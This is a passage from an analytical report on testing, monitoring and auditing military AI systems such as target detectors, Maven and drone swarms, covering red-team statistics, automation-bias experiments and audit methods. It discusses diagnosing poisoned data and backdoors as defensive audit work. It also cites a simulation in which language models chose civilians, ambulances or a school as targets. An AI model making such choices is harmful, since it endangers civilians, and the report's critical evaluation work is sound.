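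To validate a simulator, testers compare its predictions with real trials that its builders didn't use to adjust it. They might fly 40 of the simulated scenarios, including some that the simulator predicts will fail. The total number of failures can match even if the simulator is wrong about the cause, for example if it predicts four failures in fog and the real drone fails four times in dust. Forty flights without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the real failure rate is below 7.2 per cent, which is weak support for a simulated rate of 0.5 per cent.

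Validation also covers only one use of the simulator. The same simulator may predict fuel consumption well and camera performance badly. For example, the printed pattern that Shrestha and colleagues tested hid some vehicles in simulation but none in comparable photographs. For a vision system, simulation is therefore most useful for finding scenarios to test in real flight.

The Pentagon is spending more on such tools. Edwards (2026), in *Istari Wins DOW OTA for Mission Engineering Automation Testbed*, reports an agreement worth up to $50 million for a testbed that spans live, virtual and constructive environments. Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people in simulators, and constructive means simulated people with simulated equipment. Mixing the three lets a few real drones operate among hundreds of simulated ones, although each simulated part still needs its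 own validation.

### Measures beyond average accuracy

Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two detectors each label 950 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. In its 50 mistakes, the first labels vans as cars, while the second labels ambulances as armoured vehicles. Their scores are the same, but only the second detector's mistakes could lead to a missile strike on a medical team. Testers should therefore report each kind of confusion separately and set limits for the most harmful ones.

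Tests should measure how quickly a system detects targets as well as how many it detects. If a launcher needs three minutes to stop, fire and leave, a system that detects 95 per cent of launchers but takes four minutes to do so can't prevent a launch. The number of false alarms per hour is more useful to an analyst than a false-alarm percentage because it shows how much work the system creates. A test of the whole system should also measure mission results, such as how many convoys arrived safely, since a better detector doesn't help if its output reaches the convoy too late.

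### Degraded networks and missing sensors

To test a system under a degraded network, testers repeat one mission with the link in different states, such as a full connection, a five-second delay, a fifth of the data missing, and no connection for ten minutes. They should also watch the reconnection, because the system may release ten minutes of stored reports and show them as current.

A system with four sensor inputs can lose some but not all of them in 14 ways. Testers can try each one by switching inputs off, and can also feed the system a frozen picture or a wrong position. In every case they should record whether the users realised that something was wrong, because a system that loses half its detections but displays a clear warning may be safer than one that loses a tenth of them without warning.

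Simulated network loss is repeatable, so engineers can use it to compare two versions of a system fairly. A real opponent is less predictable and may jam the video, the navigation signal and the clock together, just as a launcher leaves its shelter. Some trials therefore need people who can choose when and how to interfere, using the methods of deception described earlier. A script would limit the trial to the interference its writer anticipated.

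### When a red team finds nothing

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one is harder to interpret because what it shows depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one.

Suppose assessors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a drone has a serious weakness, and that a testing team would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any week. The chance of missing it for five weeks is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. After five weeks without a finding, the probability that the drone has the weakness falls to 0.5 × 0.7^5 / (0.5 × 0.7^5 + 0.5), or about 14 per cent. If the weakness is in the radio and nobody on the team understands radios, the weekly chance of finding it is zero, so the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

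The rule of 3/n doesn't apply to attacks. A red team that makes 300 failed attempts has not shown that an enemy will succeed less than once in a hundred attempts, because an enemy doesn't choose attacks at random. An enemy that finds a working method can also use it against every copy of the system.

A red-team report should state how long the team worked, what access it had, which attacks it tried and which ones the rules excluded. The system's owner can also test the team by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system. If the team finds only two of ten, its work provides little reassurance about the real system. Finding nine provides more, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. The evidence is weaker still for agentic systems, because they can take paths that no tester tried.

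### Failures in American trials in 2025

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials worked on a software glitch, another drone boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. The companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the captain from the water.

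A person with direct knowledge blamed the accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Integrated tests are meant to catch such breakdowns, which companies can miss even when each tests its own product thoroughly. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment on the accidents.

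Anduril had several failures that year. More than a dozen drone boats running the company's software idled automatically in May because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, adds from the same Journal article that crews towed boats ashore until nine the next morning and that the idle boats were a potential hazard to other vessels. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping may well be a sensible safe mode for one boat, but it is much less safe for a group among other traffic.

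In November two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin base in Florida, one after falling from 2.4 kilometres. A Ghost X had spun out of control in January during Army training in Germany. DroneXL (2025) reports that Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction, which it said it had fixed, and that an Army officer still wanted better power management in extreme cold.

An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The company also says that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year, and that the faults in the boats and in Ghost X were fixed before work resumed. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor, "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry."

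Anduril is right that development tests should produce failures. A programme without any has probably tested too gently. But calling failures isolated is a claim about their rate, and supporting it requires a full count of comparable flights and failures. If the two crashes at Eglin had been the only ones in 2,000 hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate would be about one per 320 hours. This calculation assumes the hours were alike, but easy demonstration flights provide little evidence about a difficult launch.

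The company's claims of success need the same scrutiny. It says that an Army brigade flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 sorties and "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without it. Taken literally, that means four times as effectively. The company makes this claim without defining effectiveness, and the brigade may also have differed from the other units in training or leadership.

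### Mystic Depot and the AI Model Arena

Published trials are hard to compare because each has its own tasks and scores. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* describes the lack of proper evaluation as the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety.

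In March 2026 DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an evaluation harness under the name Mystic Depot. The harness is software that connects to any supplier's model, gives it set tasks and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that it should run on classified and isolated networks, simulate network degradation repeatably and attack models automatically. The request also covers government benchmarks, which according to ExecutiveGov should resist gaming, use open models as baselines and distinguish levels of performance.

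The most valuable requirement is a comparison of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. According to the journalist Michael Peck, DIU wants to know whether people and AI together achieve better mission outcomes than either alone. Few of the tests described so far could show this. If analysts find 80 per cent of launchers, the detector 85 per cent and the team 83 per cent, the team does better than the analysts alone but worse than the detector alone. Distinguishing 80 from 85 per cent by the usual statistical standards takes about 900 cases in each group. The groups also need different analysts, or different pictures of equal difficulty, because people remember pictures they have already seen.

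Companies had until 24 March to respond. DIU does not appear to have announced a contract or published a result since then, so Mystic Depot's only public output seems to be its list of requirements.

Britain has a working platform for testing military AI. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* introduces it as a pilot on which suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks, so that the Ministry of Defence can select some for further development. Advai, which helped build the platform, says that all models face the same realistic conditions (Advai, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells, the Arena went live in March 2026 and can generate evidence on performance, reliability, robustness and security.

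In September, the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* opened an Arena competition for models that detect military objects from drones in a swarm. Stotles' *UK4 Notice* lists the competition's value as £2.5 million. Suppliers first compete on a set dataset, and those who progress then work with military users on increasingly representative data. A third stage should follow in early 2027. The ministry does not appear to have published scores or winners.

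When many models are tested, the highest score tends to overstate the accuracy of the model that achieved it. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and each takes a separate test of 400 images. Each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be almost 84 per cent through luck. The effect is smaller when all the models are tested on the same images, but the ministry should still retest the winner on new ones and use that second score.

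Test data much closer to war than a harbour trial may soon be available. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* announces that up to 12 British companies will be able to use a Ukrainian database with sensor information from over 6 million detections, in daylight and thermal imagery. Testers will have to withhold the data from some flights from all the companies, and results from Ukrainian fields may not transfer to the Arctic or the North Atlantic.

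Evaluators may also be in short supply. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a guest article published by techUK in April 2026, counts more than 400 AI initiatives in the Ministry of Defence and calls Britain's evaluation bodies fragmented and under-resourced. It is an opinion piece, but the British officers also named a shortage of skilled people.

### Monitoring when the answers come late or never

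Hogan Lovells points out that an evaluation before deployment can't show what will happen once several organisations rely on a tool and use it closer to operational decisions. Monitoring has to cover that period, but in war it may take weeks to find out whether an object was a launcher, for example.

Suppose a detector marks 1,000 vehicles as launchers in a month. By month's end, analysts have checked 600 of those labels against later imagery and found 30 wrong. This error rate of 5 per cent applies to the whole month only if the other 400 labels have the same error rate. They may not, because analysts tend to follow up the targets that matter most and the places that drones can reach. Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if all the unchecked labels were right, to 43 per cent, if all were wrong. Reporting this range shows what share of the labels remains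 unchecked.

Late answers can also apply to a model that is no longer in use. If confirmation takes 60 days and the supplier updates the model every 30, the unit learns how well each version worked only after the supplier has replaced it. Engineers can keep a sample of recent inputs and test each new version on it as the answers arrive.

Until then they have to use indirect signs, such as changes in image brightness, the distribution of scores or how often analysts reject a label. These can give early warning of snow or a faulty camera, but they can't establish accuracy, since more rejections may mean a worse detector or more careful analysts.

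A unit will not learn about launchers that the detector never marked unless someone looks for them. It can have independent analysts examine a random sample of video frames, including frames in which the detector marked nothing. If one frame in 1,000 contains a missed launcher, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none, so finding no misses in a small sample proves little. Sampling more heavily from frames that scored just below the threshold will find more of the misses, but not vehicles that the detector scored near zero.

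The unit also needs to decide in advance what it will do with a bad result. It might agree that if an audit finds that the detector misses more than 5 per cent of launchers at dusk, a named officer will restrict it to daylight until developers have retested it. If nobody has set that limit, the officer will have to argue for it during an operation, with incomplete data and a commander who wants to keep the tool.

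## Decision support and the operator's check

Monitoring may take weeks to reveal an error, so the person who reads the system's recommendation usually has the last chance to prevent a wrong strike. How well that person can check the recommendation depends on how the system produced it, what other evidence they have, and how many more recommendations are waiting.

### From data to a recommendation

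A decision-support system might rank targets by multiplying each target's importance, which the staff set, by the probability that its label is right. Suppose a launcher has an importance of 9 and a probability of 0.70, and a radar has an importance of 7 and a probability of 0.95. The radar ranks first, with a score of 6.65 to the launcher's 6.3. If the staff raise the importance of launchers to 10, the launcher scores 7 and ranks first, although neither target has changed. The formula has no term for nearby civilians, so a launcher beside a clinic scores the same as one in an empty field.

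Software can propose plans, or courses of action, by trying many combinations of aircraft, weapons, routes and times, dropping those that break a rule, and ranking the rest. A plan can satisfy every rule and still be useless if nobody told the software that a tanker crew was due for rest. In 2025 the US Air Force compared plans made by software with plans made by human staffs. The software produced more plans and was much faster, but Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the trials, said that its plans weren't necessarily all viable. Later software may do better, but trials should also measure how long people take to check the plans. If software writes ten plans in ten seconds and an officer needs four minutes to check each against weather, fuel and enemy air defences, the officer still needs 40 minutes to check them all.

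A language model can condense hundreds of intelligence reports into a page, but it may omit the one report that contradicts the others or add a detail that appears in none of them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and tests what models remember, so it probably overstates how often a current model would err when summarising reports it has been given. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that operators will defer too readily to articulate text with precise coordinates.

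### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong recommendation, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, time to examine it, the authority to refuse, and knowledge of where the system tends to fail. At Minab, the reviewers seem to have lacked fresh evidence. The authority to refuse can also be merely formal, for instance if approving a target takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification to a superior.

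Knowledge of a model's weak spots goes out of date when the model changes. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Browne and Bailey count users' understanding of a system's limits as part of its readiness, so by their standard a new model isn't ready until its users understand its limits.

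A check can fail if any of these four conditions is missing. If each condition holds for 80 per cent of recommendations, independently of the others, all four hold for only 41 per cent (0.8^4). Even reviewers who made no mistakes themselves could then be sure of catching only about two in five errors.

### How much time there is

If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times and receive 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total, or about 29 minutes for each recommendation. Breaks, briefings and handovers might take a quarter of that time, and if two people have to review each recommendation separately, the remaining time is halved.

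| Recommendations in 24 hours | Minutes for each | With a quarter of the time lost and two separate reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 84 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 2 |

The first row is the daily average calculated from the Pentagon's total for the war with Iran. The middle row comes from Kane and Chaudhry, who write, citing The Washington Post, that Central Command used Claude within Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The last row is Katrina Manson's figure for Maven with language models.

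The number of reviewers is invented, because Central Command does not appear to have published the real figure. Staff may have examined many of the targets before the war, which would have given them far more time than the table shows.

Averages also don't show rushes, when operators have less time for each recommendation. If 300 recommendations arrive within two hours, the same 20 people have eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can complete only 640 checks in a day. A commander who has 1,000 recommendations must delay the other 360 or accept them with less scrutiny.

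### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without checking it adequately. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested both tendencies on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features hidden. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or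 a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this. If so, a short introductory course could make some users more likely to rely too heavily on AI.

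Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who can barely do the task, so the results may not apply to an experienced analyst.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with people closer to the military. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When given advice, the cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 23 per cent. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but this made almost no difference to the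 civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill is a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52 per cent, so the cadets had better reason to keep their first answer. But skill doesn't easily explain why the cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, as a force would want its officers to do.

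More accurate systems may encourage over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a detector's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and analysts who used to catch 60 per cent of its errors now catch only 20 per cent because they rarely see one. After review, 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, the same as before the detector improved.

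The advice in these experiments was a single identification. A language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation and replies to objections. Public experiments on how military staff use such models seem scarce, so it is uncertain whether the cadets would be as cautious with a persuasive written argument.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared two American air-defence systems with similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Each can identify a radar track, recommend an engagement, or fire by itself unless a person stops it. The paper found that the two services used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said that training relied on rote drills. The Navy had several sailors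 identify each track together and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of only 11 Patriot launches, and that the second shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. According to CSET, in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

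Patriot crews had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a threat, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five.

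The Navy's approach didn't prevent disaster either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as the crew rejecting correct output, whereas CSET says the crew did not seem to recognise the information. More trust in Aegis might have helped if the crew rejected its output, but not if they misread the display under stress.

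*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents largely to how the services buy and develop software. In another Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists had written a fix but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the system that long without restarting it. Better contact between crews and programmers might have prevented that accident, however much or little the crews trusted the system.

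CSET's comparison covers a few accidents, 15 years apart and under different threats, so it can't establish which service's approach is safer. It does show that human control can fail because people trust the system too much or too little.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study of civilian harm around one of Maven's first deployments. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relies on Manson's reporting that US forces introduced Maven's AI at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, and the last row of this table is derived from them.

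| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by 6 or 7 percentage points. With so few strikes, the standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points, so chance alone could explain it.

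Other changes make it hard to isolate Maven's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. The two years before Maven include some time under the new designation, which makes the comparison even less clear.

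In The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also acknowledges that AI's role is almost impossible to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Maven may have contributed to the rise in civilian deaths by helping forces find more targets, which was one of its aims. But the figures can't show that it caused the rise, or rule out that it prevented a larger one.

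The death toll is disputed. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the research institute New America's count of 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older summary, gives 91 to 167 deaths since 2007, counting only reports that the group rated as fair or that US forces confirmed. The new study's minimum is 104 for just four of those years, so the study may include weaker reports.

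The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. In The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Palantir responded to the new study by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's reply includes no supporting figures.

Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third lost his arm. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the fatal error was in judging who was inside the vehicle, and an accuracy test of the detector would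 still count this case as a success because Maven had correctly detected a vehicle.

### The case that AI can reduce harm

People make serious targeting errors without AI, and a machine can sometimes correct them. The Vincennes is the strongest example, because the correct information was already in the system. In the Pentagon data from 2024, human analysts misidentified 16 per cent of objects, although Maven did worse. The checking function that Palantir added after Minab is another example. Software can repeat such a check on every entry each night, which a tired staff can't.

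AI can also free up time for checking. Suppose it cuts the time needed to prepare a target from two hours to ten minutes. The staff can spend the other 110 minutes looking for nearby schools and clinics, or they can prepare 11 more targets. Only the first option makes each strike more careful, and the software doesn't determine which one a commander chooses.

A general-purpose language model may be a poor second checker. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, a Russian-language news report, describes a simulation of autonomous combat by the American startup Vals AI. Leading models often chose civilians, ambulances or surrendering soldiers as targets. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the Minab school in 70 per cent of cases. The report doesn't give the number of trials, and selecting targets autonomously is a different task from checking a list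 for mistakes. Still, a force should measure how many known errors such a model catches before relying on it.

These examples make it plausible that AI support can save civilians, but they don't show how often it does. The Pentagon could provide much better evidence by publishing error rates for strikes with and without AI under the same rules of engagement.

### Testing the remedies

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system. The argument applies best to the interface, which is expensive to redesign, but a commander can still add reviewers or slow the pace after that. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, with requalification where the technology requires it. Requalifying users would be a heavy burden if a new model arrived every month.

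Explanations are a popular remedy with mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "four axles and a raised tube" is useful if the analyst can open the picture and count the axles, but otherwise it only makes the label sound more convincing.

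Displaying confidence scores works only if they are calibrated and users pay attention to them. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing the AI as extensively tested made participants only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. That was a general description, so a separate score for each target might have a larger effect. The cadets' stronger response suggests that training could help.

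A system can also hide its label until the analyst has recorded their own. Participants in both aircraft experiments had to answer first, and the civilians still switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of the easier trials with AI. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiments don't show how much this rule helped. The rule is practical at moderate volumes. At five minutes each, independent judgements on 1,000 recommendations would take 83 of the 480 reviewer-hours in the earlier example, but 5,000 would take 417.

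A headquarters could measure the operator's check directly by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security already uses this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 66 to 90 per cent. Officials could then use a measured figure when they credit human review with reducing a system's risk. Regular planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when the system itself is rarely wrong.

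The software must withdraw each planted recommendation as soon as the reviewer decides, before it can reach anyone who could order a strike. The planted errors must resemble real ones, such as an outdated site record, because a bus labelled as a launcher would be too easy to catch. Planting 20 faulty recommendations among 1,000 would take about 2 per cent of the reviewers' time. The headquarters should also include correct recommendations that look surprising, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

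## Auditors and how they diagnose failures

An analyst with ten minutes can reject a bad recommendation but can't find out why the system keeps producing bad ones. Finding the cause takes weeks, wider access to records, and people with no stake in the answer.

### Operators, testers, reviewers and auditors

An operator judges one output at a time, for example by checking whether a detection box really contains a launcher, and answers to the commander waiting for it. A tester measures performance under chosen conditions, and usually works for the programme buying the system or the company selling it. An internal reviewer works in the same organisation but outside the project, and checks whether the project followed the organisation's rules. An independent auditor reports to a body that doesn't own the system, such as a legislature, and decides what to examine.

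These roles lose much of their value when one person holds two of them. A tester who designed a trial is badly placed to notice that it was too easy. Some of the British officials interviewed for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) said that suppliers who vouch for the safety of their own products are marking their own homework. Independence also requires a budget that the audited organisation does not control, because otherwise that organisation can shrink the audit without disputing its findings.

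### From scope to repair

An audit needs a question that evidence can answer. For example, an auditor could ask whether the detector found at least 80 per cent of the vehicles in view of one division's drones between March and May, and whether analysts got a warning when it couldn't. Asking whether the detector is safe would be too vague.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office, followed a typical sequence. The auditors set three questions, collected staffing data from before and after the cuts, read documents and interviewed officials. They judged whether the data were reliable enough to use and sent the Pentagon a draft for comment. The work lasted from January to June. An audit of a detector follows much the same order, with more technical work in the middle.

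The auditors first obtain the decision logs, test reports, complaints and list of approved changes. They should copy these from storage themselves, because a project team that selects the files can leave out those that reveal problems. They then rerun the supplier's test with the same model and pictures. If the supplier claimed 94 per cent and the auditors also get 94, the supplier reported its result accurately. The test may still have been easy, so the auditors repeat it on new pictures.

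Next the auditors draw cases at random, with extra cases from the most dangerous categories. The sample must include rejected recommendations and hours without any alerts, since a missed launcher won't appear among the approved strikes. Interviews work best if users replay a recent case on their own screen without their commander in the room. An analyst may then mention that the night shift always raises the display threshold because there are too many alerts. The auditors can check this against the log and compare the dates of all such changes with when errors rose.

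American government auditors build a finding from four elements: the standard that applies, what they found instead, the cause and the effect. For example, a unit's rules require a warning when the video link is poor, but the display showed none on 11 of 14 nights. An update had switched the warning off, so analysts assumed the road was empty when nothing appeared on the screen. If the auditors hadn't identified the cause, the unit might have retrained the analysts instead of repairing the display.

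Finally, the auditors return to test the repair on new cases, because developers may have fixed only the cases in the report. Some owners make no repairs. In an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Democratic members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations on weapons testing from the previous December.

### Telling failures apart

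Many failures look alike from the outside. To separate them, auditors look for an observation that would come out differently depending on the cause.

| Failure | Symptom | Likely confusion | Evidence that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The detector labels the object correctly, but the site record is wrong | A bad detector or a careless analyst | The record's newest evidence is old, and fresh imagery contradicts it |
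| Distribution shift | Errors rise with a new place, season or camera | Camouflage or a poor video link | Errors persist in undamaged recordings, even for vehicles nobody tried to hide |
| Sensor fault | Errors follow one camera or drone | Jamming | The errors move with the camera when mechanics swap it |
| Deception | Errors cluster where they help the enemy | Distribution shift, or a real lack of targets | A patrol or another kind of sensor finds something different at the same place |
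| Poisoned data | Errors share a small visual feature, and everything else works | Distribution shift | Adding the feature to clean pictures causes the error, and a model retrained without the suspect data doesn't make it |
| Altered software | Errors start at a particular time, in every place | An approved update that went wrong | Hashes or settings differ from the approved release, which gives other answers on the same inputs |
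| Misuse by operators | Results differ between shifts that use the same system | A bad detector | The log shows a correct or doubtful output that the operator misread or never opened |

The unit's own lorries help auditors recognise distribution shift because nobody hides them from the unit's drones. The retraining test for poisoned data matters because a small patch can also affect models that nobody has tampered with.

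An opinion article on AI assurance in The Cipher Brief warns that a language model that answers from a store of documents can confidently give bad answers if the documents are stale or poisoned. The answers look the same in either case, but the provenance record may show whether a document was once correct and nobody replaced it, or whether somebody recently inserted it.

### A detector that goes quiet

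In a hypothetical case, a unit moves its drones to a new region, where the enemy jams radio links, and vehicle alerts fall from 800 a week to 400. The staff suspect the unfamiliar terrain caused the drop and want to retrain the detector on local pictures.

The auditors begin with the definition of an alert. Here it means every box that the software displays, so analysts who ignore alerts can't have lowered the count. Attestation reports match the approved release and the display threshold hasn't changed, which makes altered software unlikely. All six drones show a similar fall, so one faulty camera can't be the cause. Leaving out false alarms, the number of alerts is:

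alerts = hours of usable video × vehicles in view per hour × share of vehicles detected

The hours come from the logs. To measure the other two quantities, analysts mark every vehicle in randomly chosen clips from both regions, without seeing the detector's boxes.

| | Old region | New region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of usable video a week | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Vehicles in view per hour | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
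| Share detected | 80% | 66.7% | 0.83 |
| Alerts a week | 800 | 400 | 0.50 |

Jamming explains the lost hours. The terrain could explain the lower detection rate, but so could jamming, because it degrades the video that still gets through. Each drone stores a full-quality recording on board, so the auditors run the detector on both copies of the same clips. Of 300 vehicles, it finds 231 (77 per cent) in the onboard recordings and 200 in the video as received. It finds 36 vehicles only in the onboard copy and 5 only in the received one. If the link made no difference, each of those 41 vehicles would be equally likely to be found in either copy. Assuming the vehicles are independent, a split at least this uneven would then have a probability below one in a million.

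That leaves a gap of 3 percentage points, from 80 per cent in the old region to 77 per cent on good recordings in the new one. If each figure comes from 300 vehicles, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. The terrain may therefore have had no effect, or it may have lowered the figure by almost 10 points. Retraining on local pictures would address the smallest and least certain part of the fall.

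Analysts can't mark a vehicle they can't see, so the auditors check the analysts' count by asking a patrol to watch one road for a day. The patrol counts 52 vehicles and the analysts find 50 in the drone's recordings, so traffic on that road really is lighter and the enemy isn't hiding it. Vehicles parked under nets elsewhere remain uncounted. A backdoor is also hard to rule out, because its trigger might be common only in the new region. The missed vehicles share no marking or colour, which is weak evidence against a backdoor.

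The auditors recommend running the detector on the drone, before the link can damage the picture, and sending only the boxes. This requires a smaller computer and probably a smaller model, which needs its own tests. Until then, the display should show how much video is missing, so that nobody mistakes a lack of detections for an empty road.

### Why an audit needs a team

A statistician on that audit would know how many clips to sample and that a three-point difference could be due to chance. A machine-learning specialist would think to compare the two copies of the video, and a security engineer would ask whether an intruder could have altered the logs as well as the software. Someone who has flown such missions might know that convoys in this region move at night, when the unit's drones were on the ground. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would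 find out how the analysts interpreted a screen with no alerts. A lawyer would ask whether commanders had relied on that screen when they judged the danger to civilians, and whether the contract gave the auditors a right to the recordings.

Karner and colleagues describe a similar mix of technical, legal, ethical and military knowledge, and report that it is scarce. Three or four people can cover all six fields if some have worked in two. They should examine the same cases together, rather than each approving one part.

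### Access and conclusions

What auditors can conclude depends on what the owner and the supplier let them see.

| Access | What auditors can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
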